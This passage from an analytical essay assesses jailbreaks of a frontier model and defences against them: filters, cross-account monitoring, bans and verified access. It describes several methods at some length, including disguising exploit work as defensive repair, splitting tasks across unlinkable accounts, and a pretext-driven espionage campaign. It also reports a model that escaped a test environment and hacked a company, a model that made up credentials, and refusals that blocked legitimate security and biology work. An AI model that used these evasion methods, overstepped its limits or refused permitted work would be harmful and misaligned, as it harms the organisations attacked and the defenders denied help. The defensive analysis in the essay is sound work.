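- **High-risk dual use:** work that security professionals do but that is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other available models can't find. Fable 5 should block this too.
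- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools already find. Fable 5 blocks a lot of this as a precaution.
- **Benign:** ordinary defensive work, such as debugging or repairing simple flaws.

Anthropic counts the Amazon results among the precautionary blocks. It ran the same tasks on other models, and weaker ones such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Amazon found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

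Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the technique wasn't a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, repair it and test the repair, and in her view the requests worked because they were legitimate and defensive. She added that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic then blocked the technique, but the block caused more false alarms in routine coding, which is the kind of drawback she had predicted.

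Other security professionals mostly agreed with her. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that about 100 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris also signed, but she wrote that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. Their support is therefore better evidence that defenders value such models than of what the technique could do.

Anthropic has the better case on the public results. Using Fable 5 for something Haiku 4.5 can also do gives an attacker little added capability. But the government published neither its order nor its reasons, as Just Security pointed out at the time, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had seen something worse.

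Still, two things count against Anthropic's description. The first is the exploit demonstration. Anthropic calls everything the technique produced routine defensive work, yet it lists exploit development in the high-risk group that Fable 5 is supposed to block. The exploit may have been trivial, but it seems the safeguard did not block it.

The Amazon researchers also used easy material. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that they had tested only known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. A strong model and a weak one may do equally well on such code. Showing that weaker models find the same flaws therefore establishes that these particular answers were harmless, but not what Fable 5 would have found if asked in the same way to repair code with an unknown flaw. The tests couldn't measure its ability to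 find unknown flaws, which is the ability Anthropic most wants to keep from attackers.

Better training may not remove the classifier's difficulty here, because an attacker and a defender can send the same code with the same instructions and differ only in intent. Trajectory Labs encountered the same ambiguity when it split exploit work on Fable 5.1 into requests that looked defensive.

The severity of the government's response isn't strong evidence that the jailbreak was severe either, because relations between the government and Anthropic were already terrible. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed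 the controls and didn't need to. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that about the old ones, it's hard to believe they collapsed on June 12.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four measures:

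- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The points add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. However, a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other features.

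Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is rated zero because every scanner already detects it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique rates CJS-0 because weaker models could do everything it produced, even though it would score quite high on some of the other measures. Rewording a request takes no special skill with language models, although the manual steps afterwards would lower the score for ease. Once the press had described the technique, anyone could find it. If the government was right that it opened up the model's full hacking abilities, capability gain and breadth would also be high, and the rating would probably be near the top. The scale doesn't resolve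 the June dispute, but it does show that the dispute was almost entirely about capability gain, which one can test by giving the jailbroken model harder code.

Rating jailbreaks by the harm they add makes sense for a government deciding whether to act, but it makes the scale a bad measure of whether the defences held. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the rating of every Fable 5 jailbreak drops towards zero, even though Fable 5's filters haven't improved. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a filter stops attackers. The scale also covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to most of what Pliny claimed.

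### Successes without a count of failures

A genuine public jailbreak report proves that a bypass exists, but it is very weak evidence of how often attacks work, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Suppose 10,000 people each try 100 prompts on a new model in its first week, and each prompt has a one in a million chance of working. There is about a 63% chance that at least one prompt succeeds, and a screenshot of that success would look the same if one prompt in ten had worked.

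Counts of working jailbreaks are limited evidence of progress. 0DIN, which sells tools for testing models, reported 130 for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. Some of this decline probably reflects real improvement, but the suspension cut short the testing of Fable 5, and 0DIN calls 11 a minimum. 0DIN also attributes the suspension to Pliny's viral post, whereas Anthropic and administration officials trace it to Amazon's findings.

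In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, so others can't test the claim. Keeping a dangerous method private is reasonable, but it leaves the claim as weak evidence either way.

Public reports can understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. People who jailbreak for attention publish their successes, but a criminal with a working method has every reason to keep it secret. Honest researchers may keep quiet too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds a lot of jailbreaks.) When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in the model. It also said in June that a review of recent usage had found no case of anyone bypassing its safeguards to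 produce really dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, but reviewers might also miss a jailbreak good enough to evade the classifiers.

### An espionage campaign

Pliny and the Amazon researchers weren't trying to hurt anyone, but other people are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports of misuse by the terrorist group Boko Haram, though misuse doesn't always require a jailbreak, since a model will help with many tasks that are useful to terrorists and everyone else.

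A clearer case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers pretended to work for a security company that was testing defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few of the important decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

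Neither trick was new. The false job was an invented context, and the split tasks were mosaic prompting. The campaign shows, as no success rate could, that attackers with a real purpose got sustained help from a leading commercial model over many steps and caused real harm with it.

The campaign is much weaker evidence about filters. According to Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the campaign, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. The attackers therefore probably had to get past little more than the model's refusals. The Trajectory Labs tests suggest that the same approach would have produced much less against Fable 5's classifiers.

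The campaign is also evidence about whether attackers can keep using a jailbreak. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them. The group had already broken into some of its targets by the time monitoring caught it.

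## What the evidence means for relying on input filtering

Input filters are cheap to run and work well against people who paste in a jailbreak they found online. Developers can also update them quickly. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks of the suspension, without retraining the main model. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a model has to process the prompt before it starts to answer, so a filter that finishes within that time adds no visible delay. A filter may be enough for a company that is mainly worried about casual misuse, such as customers trying to make its support bot swear.

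Input filtering is limited by how little information the filter receives. A filter that scores a single prompt has no access to the model's answer, so it has to predict how the model will respond to an ambiguous request. It will miss a conversation that escalates slowly unless the developer also gives it the earlier messages. It also has no information about the user's other accounts, which might contain the remaining pieces of a mosaic prompt.

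### A hundred million messages

Even a very accurate filter blocks far more harmless messages than malicious ones if malicious messages are rare enough. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. If its filter catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 990 malicious messages and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
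|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

The filter blocks about 100 harmless messages for every malicious one. That seems clearly worth it to stop a request for a nerve agent, but not to stop a request for a rude poem. This is a good reason to use strict filters only for a few very dangerous subjects, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic's newer classifiers do better than the filter in this example, refusing only about one real query in 2,000. Many other detectors do much worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One looked good by the usual measure, scoring a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of the runs, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks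 made up 0.1%, only one alert in 250 would be true.

The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the harmless runs that were hardest to distinguish from attacks. A filter on a chatbot would presumably have the same problem, and most of its false alerts would affect people such as biologists and security staff, whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

Making a filter stricter can block many more harmless messages. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a Llama model as a judge of whether prompts contained injections. Changing only the model's instructions raised the share of injections it caught from 11% to 93%, but also raised the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 1.4% to 18.9%. On the 100 million messages above, the stricter version would stop 820 more malicious messages and block 17.5 million more harmless ones, or over 21,000 for each additional malicious message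 stopped. A classifier trained to detect injections should have a better trade-off than this untrained judge, but making it stricter will still block more harmless messages.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else. As a result, people who asked about their lab results could be switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules that describe permitted and forbidden topics, then retrained the classifier, which made it both more lenient and better at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones.

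After the update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which Anthropic admitted made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gave no figure for how often the classifier catches attackers who adapt.

### When a second filter helps

When two filters each miss 1% of malicious messages, the share that gets past both is 0.01% only if their errors are independent. If both filters miss exactly the same messages, the second one adds nothing.

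Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 1%, the results are:

| Correlation | Share that gets past both | Out of 1,000 malicious messages |
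|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5 |
| 1 | 1% | 10 |

A correlation of just 0.1 lets through about eleven times as many messages as independence would.

Errors by real checks can be much more correlated than that. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, the two together would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules did worse than either judge alone, missing 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, about what independent errors would produce. So it seems better to combine different kinds of check than to add another of the same kind. A check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it would add. An extra pack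 of rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but blocked no additional actions when three judges were also checking.

Nobody was trying to beat the checks in Yang's test, but Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers who adapt, against seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small, old open model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. No pair's results were clearly less correlated than those of two separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards, mostly because some requests get through easily whatever the defence. One safeguard, a guard classifier, provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget then got past that classifier 19% of the time.

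Adding filters to make up for a weak one also blocks more harmless messages. Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless messages may together block almost 0.2%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately.

### Checking the answer

An output filter can catch an answer even if the attacker has disguised the question. In Anthropic's replay of its bounty prompts, adding one stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. But it may make users wait. Sun and colleagues explain that the developer can either hold the answer back until the filter has checked it, which delays the first words, or show the answer as the model writes it, but then the developer can't take back what the user has already read. The filter adds little privacy risk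 because it can discard the text immediately after checking it. It doesn't help against a mosaic prompt, where every answer is harmless on its own.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

A dynamic attack usually leaves evidence across many prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Each variation may look only mildly suspicious, but hundreds together are hard to mistake for ordinary use.

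A careful attacker can spread the work over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack to test monitors. A fairly weak model divided a set of hard hacking exercises into pieces and passed each piece to GPT-5.2 as ordinary engineering work. It solved 37% to 40% of the exercises this way, but none alone. A standard monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

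They then built a monitor that compares conversations. It gives each request a suspicion score and converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which it uses to group the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model is used to check whether the most suspicious ones belong to one attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step, so most users notice no delay.

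With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 66% of the attacks, a modest improvement on the 55% caught by the best standard monitor at the same false positive rate. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked even one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was 1.47%, which would mean about 1.5 million wrongful refusals in 100 million conversations. Real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. On these numbers, it would be more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for blocking requests automatically.

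The results on ordinary jailbreaks were more promising. Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using over 1,000 user IDs, and could see its suspicion scores. The monitor caught jailbreaks it wasn't designed for, because people reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. Renaming files or changing the vocabulary could still split an attack across several groups and delay detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can get past the monitor.

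Sun and colleagues are much more pessimistic about mosaic prompts. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different harmless piece of code. The accounts might belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the pieces. The requests could be identical in both cases, so a monitor can't tell from them who will combine the answers, however intelligent it is.

The tests covered 91 tasks and over 11,000 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences tested stopped the attacks within these limits. An attacker who adapted, learning only from which requests the defence blocked, succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed approach.

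This case is deliberately hard, because ordinary users also want every piece of every task. Hundreds of odd variations on one forbidden request are much easier to spot. Monitoring therefore seems more useful against someone searching for a jailbreak than against someone combining the answers to ordinary-looking requests, at least if the attacker can open accounts that nobody can link to each other.

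Monitoring also requires the developer to keep data, which many businesses don't want. Some had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has generally required these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A bank or a law firm may still not be allowed to accept the storage.

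Both leading companies are trying to reduce this drawback. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the records for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November. It should help a company catch a rogue employee or a thief using its login details, but it seems less useful if the customer is the attacker, since the warnings go to the customer.

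OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers behind it. Under OpenAI's *Your data*, the company may still withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

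### Banning accounts and verifying users

A filter is much stronger if failed attempts have consequences. Suppose every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after five blocked prompts, the chance falls to about 5% per account, and the attacker needs about 20 accounts on average to succeed once.

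How much banning accounts helps depends on how hard it is to get another one. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 10,000 messages can expect ten wrongful blocks, so a rule that closed any account after five blocks would ban the chatbot's most frequent users. A developer has to look for a concentrated pattern of blocks instead. Banning a stolen account also punishes the person it was stolen from. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved login details stolen from businesses.

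Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports a more specific case, but such cases show only that the company catches some people. UK AISI's boundary point jailbreaking relied on accounts that were exempt from bans, which is indirect evidence that bans matter.

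Verified access instead gives trusted people fewer restrictions. This makes sense when an attacker and a defender would type the same request, because the developer can check who is asking. Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers' restrictions after manually checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they follow Anthropic's policies and how well they protect information. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and concedes that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers. For biological AI tools in general, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk and the checks each user has passed.

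The checks are a burden for the people who need them. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the developer's own product. Claude found a problem with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. To get an exemption, the developer would have had to submit an identity document, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry blog post, but the complaint is reasonable. Large research institutions can handle this paperwork much more easily than small companies can.

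Verification also doesn't protect the developer against people who pass the checks and then misuse their access, or against criminals who steal a verified user's account. There is little public evidence on how often either happens. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that today's evaluations mostly test the safeguards around the model and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring.

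### Fixing jailbreaks after someone reports them

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. TIME reported that Anthropic's bounty programme had so far turned up one universal jailbreak, which the company patched, paying the finder $25,000. A fix can also make a filter stricter for everyone, as when Fable 5's new classifier started flagging more routine coding.

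But the developer has to hear about the jailbreak first. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak. His report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this.

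OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign agreements not to talk about what they find. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic also has a newer channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing such an agreement, and can publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

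This secrecy matters to any company that builds on these models. If a model has no publicly known jailbreaks, that may be because nobody has found one, because the finder can't talk about it, or because the developer never answered the person who reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer at the same time, and allow publication after developers have had time to fix the problem. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model has had and how long the fixes took. Conventional software security has had a body that does much of this since 1988.

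A clearinghouse would also create risks, because a jailbreak that works on several models is dangerous until the slowest developer has fixed it, and copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix. That is a good reason to withhold the details for a while, but not to keep the number of jailbreaks secret.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent with the right tools can delete a company's database in a single step. The deployer can check the action itself, or never give the agent permission to delete anything, instead of trying to recognise every prompt that might lead to the deletion. The rules that Yang tested are 174 patterns that software compares with the text of each proposed action, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

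One set of fixed rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions from a technical area it wasn't written for, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Strict permissions are more reliable, which is why adaptive attackers never got the system in *Composable Trust for Language Models* to authorise an action. But strict permissions also limit what the agent can do, or make it stop more often to ask a person. They are better for privacy than monitoring because they don't require any extra storage of conversations.

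These limits defend well against prompt injection, where the user and the deployer both want the agent to behave, but they do much less against a jailbreaker. Someone who wants working ransomware needs only the text the model produces, and if they run the agent on their own computer, they set its permissions themselves.

### How much legitimate work to block

Jailbreak researchers mostly agree that filters are useful but limited. UK AISI recommends layers of defence so that security doesn't depend on any single part, and the big developers say much the same. Davies emphasises that his team has broken every system it tested, while FAR.AI emphasises that many jailbreaks that still work exploit weaknesses competitors have already fixed. Both can be right, because a model with every known jailbreak fixed would be much safer than Grok 4.5, but a skilled attacker could still find a new one. Patching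 is also less effective against an automated search such as boundary point jailbreaking, because an attacker can rerun it after each fix.

How much input filtering hinders legitimate users is more disputed. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that defenders can no longer safely rely on models that refuse security work. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Most organisations don't have the expertise to switch models during an emergency.

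Bianco adds that attackers can avoid this problem by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. On this view, a broad filter mainly slows down the people it is supposed to protect. The Hugging Face case illustrates this well, but a single incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen. Bianco writes for Cisco, which sells security products. He sensibly advises security teams to record how often their models refuse.

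His argument about attackers depends on how capable the unrestricted models are. While those models stay months behind the leading ones, as UK AISI found for hacking in July, a filter still delays attackers. The case for a broad filter is therefore strongest just after a very capable model comes out, and weakens as open models catch up. Anthropic's handling of biology roughly fits this pattern, since it started with an extremely broad filter and narrowed it later, though it did this because the classifier had improved.

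Verified access is the obvious compromise, but approval that takes several days comes too late for a security team already under attack. Teams would need to get approved in advance and keep a less restricted model ready in case their usual one refuses.

### What a deployer can find out

A company that wants to rely on a filter needs to know how many attacks it stops and how many harmless requests it blocks. Developers publish these figures in different forms, if at all. GovAI therefore proposes that they all use a standard way to report false positives and how easily people can bypass their safeguards. It also wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms. Separate results would help a bank that uses a model through a cloud provider, for example, because it can't assume that a test of the consumer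 chatbot applies to the version it uses.

A standardized test can also give false reassurance. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced the "resilience gap", the drop in a model's safety score under a standard set of jailbreaks. Using the same attacks on every model makes models easier to compare, but developers can train against those attacks, so a small gap provides little evidence of how a model would hold up against attackers who adapt. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has the same limitation because its techniques are also static.

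No standard yet specifies which combination of safeguards a deployer should use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry list of protections against biological misuse, names no ideal combination because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

A deployer can measure false positives by running the filter on a sample of its own past traffic and checking what it blocks. Measuring resistance to dynamic attacks is harder, because the deployer would have to hire skilled people to attack the whole system, let them revise their attacks after each failure, and repeat the test whenever the model or the filter changes.
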